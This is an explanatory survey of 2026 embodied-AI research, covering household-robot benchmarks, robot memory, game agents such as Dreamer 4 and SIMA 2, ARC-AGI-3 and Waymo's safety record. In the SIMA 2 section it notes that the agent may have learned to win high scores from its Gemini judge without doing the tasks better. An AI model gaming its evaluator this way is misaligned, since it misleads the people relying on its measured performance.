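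Because the tasks were fixed, the winners replaced the written instruction with a learned list of numbers for each task. They also changed the random noise from which flow matching starts. In real movements, neighbouring steps are similar and some joints move together, so they drew noise with partly the same pattern:

ε ~ N(0, 0.5Σ + 0.5I)

Σ describes how strongly each of the 690 numbers in an action chunk varies with every other, and I stands for independent noise. Σ also helped join the chunks smoothly. The robot carried out 26 of its 30 predicted actions and used the last four to guide the start of the next chunk. Σ determined how any adjustment to those four spread to the later actions.

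To keep track of the task, the team cut each demonstration into 5 to 15 stages of equal length and trained the model to recognise the current stage from the camera images. Single guesses were unreliable. For example, when the robot had just picked up a radio, the model sometimes guessed that it was about to put the radio back, which comes several stages later. The team therefore used a voting program based on the last three guesses. The program moved forward one stage if at least two guesses were for the next stage, or if all three were for the stage after that. It went back one stage only if all three were for the previous stage. The policy received the resulting stage as an input.

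Recovering from mistakes was harder to learn because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of it. When an operator failed at a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, and the failure was not recorded in the data. A robot that closed its gripper on empty air often got stuck because it had seen hardly any examples of a gripper reopening after a miss. The winners added a rule that opened the gripper if it was fully closed at a stage where no demonstrator had closed it, so the policy could try again. In 39 trials across 13 tasks, this rule multiplied the Q-score by 2.2.

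The robot could therefore correct a missed grasp, but only because people had written the check for it. Some recovery also came from training. Models trained on one task never recovered from mistakes, while the model trained on all 50 sometimes picked up things it had dropped, probably because other tasks involved picking things up from odd places.

### From 12% to 48%

He and colleagues give the top results on the hidden scenes in 2026:

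| Team | Method | Q-score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star | Hierarchical self-improvement | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | WAM | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | WAM | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | A²-MEAS | 0.498 | 32.0% |

A team called The North Star, from Huawei, had come fourth in 2025 with a success rate of 7.6%.

On the 50 tasks from 2025, IF1001, the team of He and colleagues, succeeded in 38.1% of public trials under the shorter time limit, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. Easier new tasks therefore don't explain the rise. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% on the same 50 tasks for A²-MEAS.

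Longer training explains part of the improvement. The 2025 winners kept π0.5, trained it for longer on all 100 tasks and fixed several faults. Its Q-score on the old tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). IF1001 switched from π0.5 to a WAM, Nvidia's Cosmos 3, and credits the switch with a large improvement. But the two teams' general policies had fairly close Q-scores on all 100 tasks, with 0.392 for π0.5 and 0.434 for Cosmos 3.

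Much of IF1001's lead came from specialisation. The team trained small sets of extra parameters for 17 groups of tasks, with no two tasks in a group starting in the same room. This raised the success rate from 21.3% to 26.9%. The final system, which also had separate parameters for picking, placing, opening and closing, reached about 41%. The team used the public scenes to choose the best settings for each task, which could have inflated that figure, but the result on the hidden scenes was almost identical.

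The system is also inconsistent. If the team counted only the best result for each scene across all the versions it had tried, the success rate would be 79.5%. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid this, and with enough attempts even a weak policy will look good. Still, the figure suggests that the system can succeed in most of the scenes.

Larchenko and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 14 of the tasks that π0.5 did worst on. Before the test, Astra practised on training scenes. It saved the scene just before a difficult step, tried the step, compared its movements with a demonstration if it kept failing, and wrote down what worked. In the test it had only its notes, its record of the practice and the robot's normal sensors. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for π0.5. This somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the team chose some of the tasks after seeing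 Astra do better on them. A typical trial took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Astra was less useful as a supervisor. In an earlier version, a second language model watched π0.5 and called Astra for short rescues when the robot stopped making progress. The team could not attribute any improvement to the rescues.

### Why the robots failed

Larchenko and colleagues reviewed the failures of their 2025 and 2026 policies on the same ten tasks, without Astra's help. The success rate rose from 20% to 36%, so there were about 80 failures for 2025 and 64 for 2026. When a failure had several causes, the reviewers divided it equally among those causes.

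| Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy grasping or placing | 29.8 (37%) | 32.2 (50%) |
| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 (16%) | 6.7 (10%) |
| Robot fell over | 7.2 (9%) | 4.5 (7%) |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 (4%) | 0 |
| Other causes, including confusion and poor reasoning | 27.2 (34%) | 20.6 (32%) |

(The percentages and the last row assume that the reviewers labelled every failed trial.)

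The labels are subjective, as the Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* acknowledges, but the main pattern is clear. Grasping now accounts for half the failures, partly because more trials reach a difficult grasp. Navigation was rarely a problem in 2025, although the robot occasionally went to the location for a different task.

Forgetting has no category of its own. It can appear as steps done in the wrong order, or as a search that keeps returning to the same area. But a wrong order isn't always a memory failure. In one 2026 task, the robot had the correct stage as an input and still sometimes reached for the books before it had positioned the box they belonged in. Many of the 2025 errors occurred because the robot had learned to stop too early from recordings in which the operator kept moving after finishing the task. Cutting off the ends of the recordings probably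 removed many of these errors.

The team also tried to teach recovery directly by adding recordings of it. This raised success at turning on the radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%, but producing such recordings for 100 tasks would have taken too long.

### When two moments look the same

A robot holding a radio sees almost the same thing whether it has just picked the radio up or is about to put it back. Most policies receive only the current images, or a few recent ones, so they can't tell the two moments apart. If s is the stage of the task and o the current observation, a policy that copies its demonstrations perfectly will choose action a with probability

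π(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × π(a | o, s)

If half the recordings of this view come from the start of the task and half from the end, the policy will put the radio down half the time, even if it has only just picked it up. More demonstrations of the same kind will not help, because the policy needs information from earlier in the task that the current view doesn't show.

The stage tracker is only a partial remedy because it can record that the robot is in stage 2, but not which cupboard it has searched. IF1001 also tested how much the tracker's guesses helped by replacing them with a clock that moved through the stages at a fixed rate. The success rate fell from 26.9% to 25.2% over about 1,000 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

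Giving the policy more past images can make it perform worse. It may learn to continue whatever it was doing in the earlier images, which works in smooth demonstrations but fails after a mistake. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one past image to Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 lowered its progress score on assembling a toy car from 57% to 39.5%. Long histories are also slow to process if the model has to go through every past image at each step.

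### RoboTTT: storing the past in the network

RoboTTT, from Nvidia and two universities, adds small networks to GR00T N1.7 that keep learning while the robot works. Their parameters W, called fast weights, serve as the memory. At each step t, the model turns its current internal state into three lists of numbers: a key Kₜ, a value Vₜ and a query Qₜ. It first adjusts the fast weights so that the key leads to the value:

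Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖f(Kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − Vₜ‖²

Here f is the small network, η sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The model then calculates f(Qₜ; Wₜ) to retrieve information for the next action.

In the simplest case, f multiplies the key by a single number W. Suppose W starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, and η is 0.25. The first update moves W to 0.5, and a second update with the same key and value moves it to 0.75. The repeated observation changes the memory less, which is useful because most camera images resemble the one before. The memory stays the same size however long the task lasts, so the robot doesn't slow down. Every trial begins with the same weights, so nothing carries over from the previous one.

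In the first stage of training, the model processed stretches of up to 8,000 steps, or more than four minutes, and learned what to store. Jiang and colleagues then tested it on three assembly tasks with real robot arms. GDN, one of the comparison models, has a simpler kind of memory.

| Complete successes | RoboTTT | GDN | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with one past image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car, 2 minutes | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
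| Electric circuit, 1 minute | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Gear robot, 5 minutes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two successes on the longest task could be luck, but RoboTTT's overall lead is large. Training with longer memory also raised the average progress score, from 43.9% with 1,000 steps to 71.5% with 8,000.

The clearest evidence that RoboTTT uses its memory comes from a test in which the robot watched a person assemble a new circuit by hand before trying to build it. The written instruction was the same for every circuit, so the robot had to remember what it had seen. RoboTTT built the right circuit in 6 of 10 trials and GDN, the simpler memory, in none. GDN did nearly as well as RoboTTT when someone removed a part that the robot had already fitted to the car. RoboTTT put the part back in 33 of 40 trials, GDN in 31 and the ordinary GR00T in 21.

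RoboTTT can also learn from mistakes in a way that ordinary copying can't. The researchers trained it on recordings in which a person took over after the robot went wrong. Both the mistake and the correction went into the fast weights, but the model learned to reproduce only the correction. This raised RoboTTT's progress score on the car by 36%, while training on the corrections alone gave the two models with memory an average gain of 13%. After missing a screw, RoboTTT would lift the drill, line it up again and retry. The models without this memory tended to move on to the next stage as if the screw were tight.

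### Why high scores on short tests mislead

LIBERO's short tabletop tasks are nearly solved. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports a success rate of 95.3% for NEO-VLA, a fairly small model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia. π0.5 also does very well on LIBERO, yet the policy built on it completed only 12.4% of its BEHAVIOR trials in 2025. Task length alone could produce such a gap, since small chances of failure compound over many steps.

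LIBERO also tests policies in scenes very similar to those they trained on. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks scored zero on some of the altered versions. LIBERO-Plus, also from 2025, varies the object layout, camera position, robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. Modest changes to the camera position or starting pose cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but only because the models largely ignored it.

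Newer models handle some of these changes much better. NEO-VLA scored 89.7% overall on LIBERO-Plus and did particularly well with moved cameras and noisy images. Continuing to train the model on general image and language tasks alongside the robot data raised success from 10.7% to 69.4% on a different benchmark, where policies trained in tidy scenes were tested in randomly altered ones. A particular weakness can still go unnoticed in an overall score, such as π0.5's tendency to reach for an object's old location.

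Rankings are even less informative, because they don't show how often the robot finishes the job. Docca reports top-three places for GR00T 2, including one on RoboCasa365, a large benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks.

Long tasks don't prevent memorisation either. Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 policy had a Q-score of 0.757 on cooking bacon, but their better-trained 2026 policy scored zero. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration. The change in height probably explains much of the drop, although the policy also scored zero in the other three scenes.

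## SIMA 2, Dreamer 4 and ARC-AGI-3: agents in games and generated worlds

The BEHAVIOR robots learned each chore from recordings of it that contained almost no mistakes. An agent in a game can make its own mistakes, because a failed attempt breaks nothing and the game can restart at once. Dreamer 4 practises inside a world model of a game without playing the game itself. SIMA 2 plays many games and practises tasks that another model sets for it. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games without instructions, so an agent has to act to find out what its actions do.

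### Dreamer 4: practice inside a predicted game

Minecraft is a game set in a world of blocks, where players gather materials and turn them into tools. Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps. The player makes a wooden pickaxe, uses it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, and uses that to dig iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, which is needed to dig diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

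An earlier agent, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds without any human recordings. Every copy the researchers trained found one within 100 million steps of play (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). A half-trained robot can't practise so freely, because it might break something and a person would have to reset the scene each time. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set a harder condition, in which their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play and did not enter the game until the test.

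Training has three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict the next frame of video from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It uses a fast variant of flow matching that needs only four steps per frame, so it runs at about the speed of the game on one graphics chip.
2. The engineers extend the same network to output actions and rewards. It learns to copy what players did in each of 20 short tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to recognise when a task has succeeded.
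3. The policy practises. It chooses actions, the world model predicts what they lead to, and the network's own reward output judges the result.

In the third stage, the policy tries to increase the total predicted reward, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ = 0.997

At 20 steps a second, a reward loses half its weight for every 11.5 seconds of delay. A diamond 20 minutes away would carry almost no weight, so the agent depends on the short tasks.

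As in RECAP, an action has a positive advantage if it leads to a better result than a value function expected. Dreamer 4 ignores the size of the advantage and uses only its sign to sort actions into good and bad. Training then reduces the loss

L = ½ × (average of ln π(a | s) over bad actions − average of ln π(a | s) over good actions) + 0.3 × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. The bracket shrinks as good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. The last term grows as the policy moves away from π₀, the version that copied the players. This discourages the policy from wandering into strange situations where the world model's predictions are probably wrong.

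Each agent then played 1,000 episodes in the real game. Each episode lasted 60 minutes, and the agent started with an empty inventory in a newly generated world.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained by OpenAI on 270,000 hours of YouTube play | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying the recordings, from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| VLA built on Google's Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
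| Dreamer 4 before the third stage | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Seven diamonds in 1,000 hours of play is a low rate, though no other agent found any. The iron pickaxes are better evidence that the practice worked. The last two rows show the same network before and after practice, which raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to a pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The Gemma 3 result supports DreamZero's finding that a model trained to predict video is a good starting point for a policy. Gemma 3 had learned from far more data, but copying worked better when it started from the world model's network.

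During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 instructions from the first ten logs to the diamond, so it did not have to work out the order of the steps. Its world model shapes the policy during training, much as the value function did for π∗0.6. Unlike V-JEPA 2, Dreamer 4 doesn't compare possible futures before it acts.

### Where imagined practice breaks down

To test the world model, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added a large structure that the player had not built.

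Dreamer 4's world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, so a wall may look different if the player turns away from it for longer than that. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change too. Half of the data in the second training stage showed players completing a task. The researchers left this half out when training the model's predictions, to keep it from predicting success too often.

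The world model was trained on all the video but given the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. It still got 85% to 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on how the researchers measured picture accuracy. This is encouraging for robotics, where recorded motor commands are scarce.

Practising a robot's policy this way is harder. Wu and colleagues point out that a fixed world model fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. World-VLA-Loop, one of the systems they describe, therefore adds the improved policy's attempts to the world model's training data. DayDreamer, which *Physical AI* covers, kept collecting new experience on physical robots while it practised in imagination. *Dream to Remember* (2026) reports a decision not to improve a policy inside one of its robot world models because the model's predictions were too inaccurate.

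### SIMA 2: one player for many games

Dreamer 4 learned one game, but in *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained a single agent to follow instructions in many games. SIMA 2 is a VLA built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. It sees only the screen, as a human player does, and outputs text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements.

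Most of SIMA 2's training data is recorded human play. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. Finally, SIMA 2 practised tasks whose results a program could check.

In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported task completion of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The people knew the games well, but some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without the limits. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at handling objects and was weaker at combat and gathering resources. In some tests, it also had to stay still after finishing, to check whether it noticed that it had succeeded.

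The game training was essential at the time. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. Those are 2025 models, and GPT-6 Astra's results with robot arms suggest that newer ones may need much less specialised training. The training also reduced SIMA 2's scores on other tests, to 15% below the original model's in mathematics and 20% below in science.

The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never played, the Viking village-building game ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds taken from the MineDojo benchmark, while SIMA 1 did so in two. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts in about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks.

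The team believes SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these newcomers, but cautions against a direct comparison because people mostly ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. The comparison also applies only to people's first attempts, because they learned how the game worked within two or three tasks.

### Setting its own exercises

SIMA 2 can learn from experience in a new game with the help of two more Gemini models. One sets a task that seems achievable in the current scene. SIMA 2 attempts it, and the other model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

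SIMA 2 at first completed less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. However, the Gemini scorer supplied both the training signal and the final results, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to get high scores from Gemini rather than to do the tasks better. The team had adjusted the scorer to match human preferences, but only on a small set of attempts.

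In a separate, more convincing trial, people gave the self-trained agent instructions for advancing through ASKA. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. In this case, the task-setting model had identified that SIMA 2 was poor at using ASKA's crafting menu and had set it tasks to practise this.

### Genie 3: worlds without a game engine

The team also tested SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive world model. Genie 3 starts from a written description or an image and generates each new view from what came before and the player's latest key press. It has no game engine, which would ordinarily store the position of every object and calculate what happens to it by fixed rules. As Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains, if the player bumps into a ball, the model itself has to make it roll. Similarly, if the player turns away from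 a house and then back, the same house reappears only if the model draws it again.

Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for several minutes at up to 720p. Genie 2's stayed consistent for less than 20 seconds, according to BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* adds that the range of actions is restricted and that worlds with several independent characters are unreliable. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Genie 3 with their model on Minecraft tasks because Genie 3 offers only camera movement and one general "interact" button.

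SIMA 2 could find its way to named places in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, although it had trained only on games and research simulations. It then practised on tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in generated natural landscapes. Most of the tasks were about navigation, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent could learn to handle objects in such a world.

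Google has since put Genie 3 to wider use. On 29 January 2026 it announced a prototype for some American subscribers (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The prototype limits each session to 60 seconds and can respond slowly to the controls (Quantum Zeitgeist, *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*). The driverless taxi company Waymo built a driving simulator on Genie 3, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Google also announced an extension that uses real locations from Street View. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, two members of the Genie team interviewed for the article are thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation rather than entertainment.

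### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

SIMA 2 receives an instruction for every task, but agents in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, are not told the goal or what their controls do. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent has up to five keys, an undo command and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, and the games are turn-based. This is a very simple form of embodiment, but the test places unusual emphasis on learning what actions do.

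In a game called tu93, the player moves through a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it when it could write and run code. Astra first worked out how to move and wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what appeared on the screen, which would reveal a wrong rule. Astra predicted the results of its moves, checked the predictions and used them to plan, so it came closer than most of the other systems to doing everything the four questions cover.

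*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, explains how the score rewards efficiency. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (According to the paper's text, a level's score can reach 115%, but this formula allows 132%.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person on each scores 25%.

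The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). Official scores come from 55 of the private games, which are harder than the public ones and use different rules.

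### From 0.5% to 100%

Before the launch, the best approach was a guided form of trial and error. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that predicted which actions would change the picture. General-purpose models did much worse on the full benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the launch, still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. The rest of the rise took a few months, according to ARC Prize's *Results*:

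| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

Models from other companies are far behind. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October.

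Memory accounts for much of GPT-6's score. In the foundation's standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best result was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The difference was largest when Astra had little time to reason: it scored 17.5% in the first set-up and 98.0% in the second. Astra also controlled robot arms better when its software kept every image from the trial.

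With OpenAI's system, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Because the games were private, Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it could have trained on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that models trained on tasks similar to those in its two earlier benchmarks, partly because Gemini 3 matched their number codes to the right colours without being told the code. ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress, but notes that these games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of the real world.

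### What carries over to robots

In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, but when a robot closes its gripper, the cup may slip, and the cameras may not show it. Astra's first robot software succeeded in only 22% of RoboDojo trials in the same month that Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, so discovering the rules of a new situation is probably not the main thing robots lack. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

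A robot can also explore without a task. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, rewarded a robot arm for making movements whose results it could not yet predict. Large, fast movements are always hard to predict, and a simple reward for prediction error would encourage the arm to flail about. They therefore compared the error e with b, the error that a second network expected for that movement:

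reward = max(0, ln e − ln b)

The arm gets no reward for a movement that is as unpredictable as expected, and a large reward for one that is more unpredictable than expected. Adding this reward to one for unfamiliar images cut the vision model's errors in reconstructing images by 14.5%. Without the comparison to expected unpredictability, the reduction was 6.8%. The experiment didn't measure how well the arm could do a job, and it took place in a simulator, where 10 million steps of random-looking movement do no damage.

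### Training with randomised physics

A physics simulator calculates movement from equations rather than learning it from video, but its values for friction, weight and motor strength are never exactly right. A policy trained in the simulator can depend on these inexact values and then fail on a real robot. Engineers call the difference between the simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap.

The usual way to narrow it is to change the physics in every trial, a method called domain randomisation. Training looks for the policy parameters θ that give the highest average reward:

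J(θ) = E[R(θ, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random set of physical properties, R is the reward the policy earns under them, and E is the average over many such sets. Suppose engineers estimate a floor's friction coefficient at 0.9, but it is really 0.7. A policy trained only at 0.9 may slip, while one trained on values from 0.4 to 1.2 has already walked on similar floors. If the range is too wide, the robot may shuffle everywhere as if it were on ice. A policy with some memory can avoid this by estimating how slippery the floor is from its first few steps.

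This worked first for walking, and Figure trained the layer that keeps Helix 02 balanced in much the same way. Walking suits simulation because the manufacturer knows the shape and weight of the robot's body, and the feet touch a fairly rigid floor at only a few places. The policy can rely on joint and motion sensors, so the simulator doesn't need to produce realistic images. A foot that lands a centimetre off target rarely matters, since the next step can correct the error. The reward is also easy to calculate from the robot's speed and whether it is still upright.

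### Contact, cloth and cables

A robot hand must handle objects that nobody has measured, and tiny errors can decide whether it succeeds. When two hard surfaces press together, the force is roughly F = kδ, where k is the stiffness and δ is how far they press into each other. With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of a tenth of a millimetre changes the force by 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. In a simulator, that error can determine whether a plug slides into its socket or jams. Friction at the fingertips can also determine whether the hand holds a cup or drops it.

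Cloth and cables add another difficulty because they change shape. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup. A simulator that represents a towel as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers for the positions alone, and has to check whether the towel is touching itself. A camera can't detect how stiff a cable is or how much it has twisted, although both affect how the cable moves when the robot lets go. Randomising all these properties helps less than it does for floors, because a grip that suits a thin silk scarf may not suit a thick towel.

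Current tools are meant to make such training practical. Isaac Lab 3.0, Nvidia's open software for training robots in simulation, works with Newton, an open-source physics engine that can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints. Docca reports that training a robot hand to work from camera images was up to 2.5 times as fast with this pair as with the previous version of Isaac Lab and Nvidia's older engine, PhysX. Faster training allows more practice, but that does not help if the simulated cable bends differently from a real one.

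Developers can also adjust the simulator to match the real object. MicroAGI, for example, uses AI agents to build and calibrate simulations in Isaac Lab and Newton. It then uses reinforcement learning in those simulations to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables with a YAM arm. Nvidia's announcement doesn't include a success rate for the real arm.

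## Waymo's driverless taxis and robots in factories: reliability in daily use

In laboratory tests, a robot attempts a task a few dozen or a few hundred times. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. This is the largest service that embodied agents provide to the public, and its record shows how rare failures have to be before a company can leave an agent to work alone.

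InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Waymo gave 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, twice as many as in April 2025. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company operated in 15 American cities by November. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the regulator's data to report about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, a record for the state. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. In February, Waymo (2026) expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year.

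### Predicting traffic and choosing a path

A Waymo car combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and compares what they detect with a detailed map. Waymo said in December 2025 that a fast network processes the sensor data, while a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes, such as a burning car in the road. Another network uses the output of both to predict how other road users will move and to propose paths for the car. A separate layer of software then checks the chosen path.

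Planners of this kind generally choose the path with the lowest expected cost. If τ is a possible path and f₁, f₂ and so on are the possible movements of everyone else, the cost is

J(τ) = Σₖ P(fₖ | τ) × C(τ, fₖ)

P is the probability of each future and C is how bad the result would be. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 5% chance of stepping out. Driving on has a penalty of 0 points if the pedestrian waits and 1,000 if they step out, so its expected penalty is 50. Slowing down has a penalty of 10 points if they wait and 20 if they step out, so its expected penalty is 10.5. The car therefore slows down, although the pedestrian will probably wait. P depends on τ because people react to the car. For example, a driver in the next lane may brake if the taxi starts to merge.

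The car carries out the first part of its path, looks again and makes a new plan, as V-JEPA 2 does. It therefore chooses between actions by predicting their results, but it mostly predicts where everything on the road will be in the next few seconds.

A simulator lets engineers test new software on situations that rarely happen or would be dangerous to stage. They can replay a recorded drive, but the other cars in the recording don't react if the new software brakes earlier, so the simulator has to predict their responses. Waymo's simulator built on Genie 3 generates camera images and lidar readings, and engineers can use it to simulate what would have happened if the car had taken another path.

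In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. At that speed the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy. The comparison depends on Waymo's own model of a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation.

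### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts their crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and compares them with an estimate of how many crashes people would have over the same distance. The estimate uses police crash records and the miles people drive in the same cities. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive, since they spend more time in busy districts than people do.

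| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

(The counts are worked out from the published percentages and differences.)

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. If we treat the human estimate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries. The two results are not independent, because the new total includes those 56 million miles.

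Waymo's cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had an estimated 404. The reduction is only 48% for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The human estimate is the weakest part of the comparison. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But it may also undercount its own serious crashes, because it includes only those confirmed by a police report and may not get every report in time. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. The human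 average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

Two omissions matter more. The estimate for human drivers excludes freeways, so the comparison can't show how safe Waymo's cars are there. Crash reports also leave out problems a car causes without hitting anything. The Verge's 2026 article on Waymo's safety data describes a driverless car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

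### School buses, flood water and closed lanes

Waymo has reported several such failures in recalls since December 2025. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it usually remedies the defect by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software |
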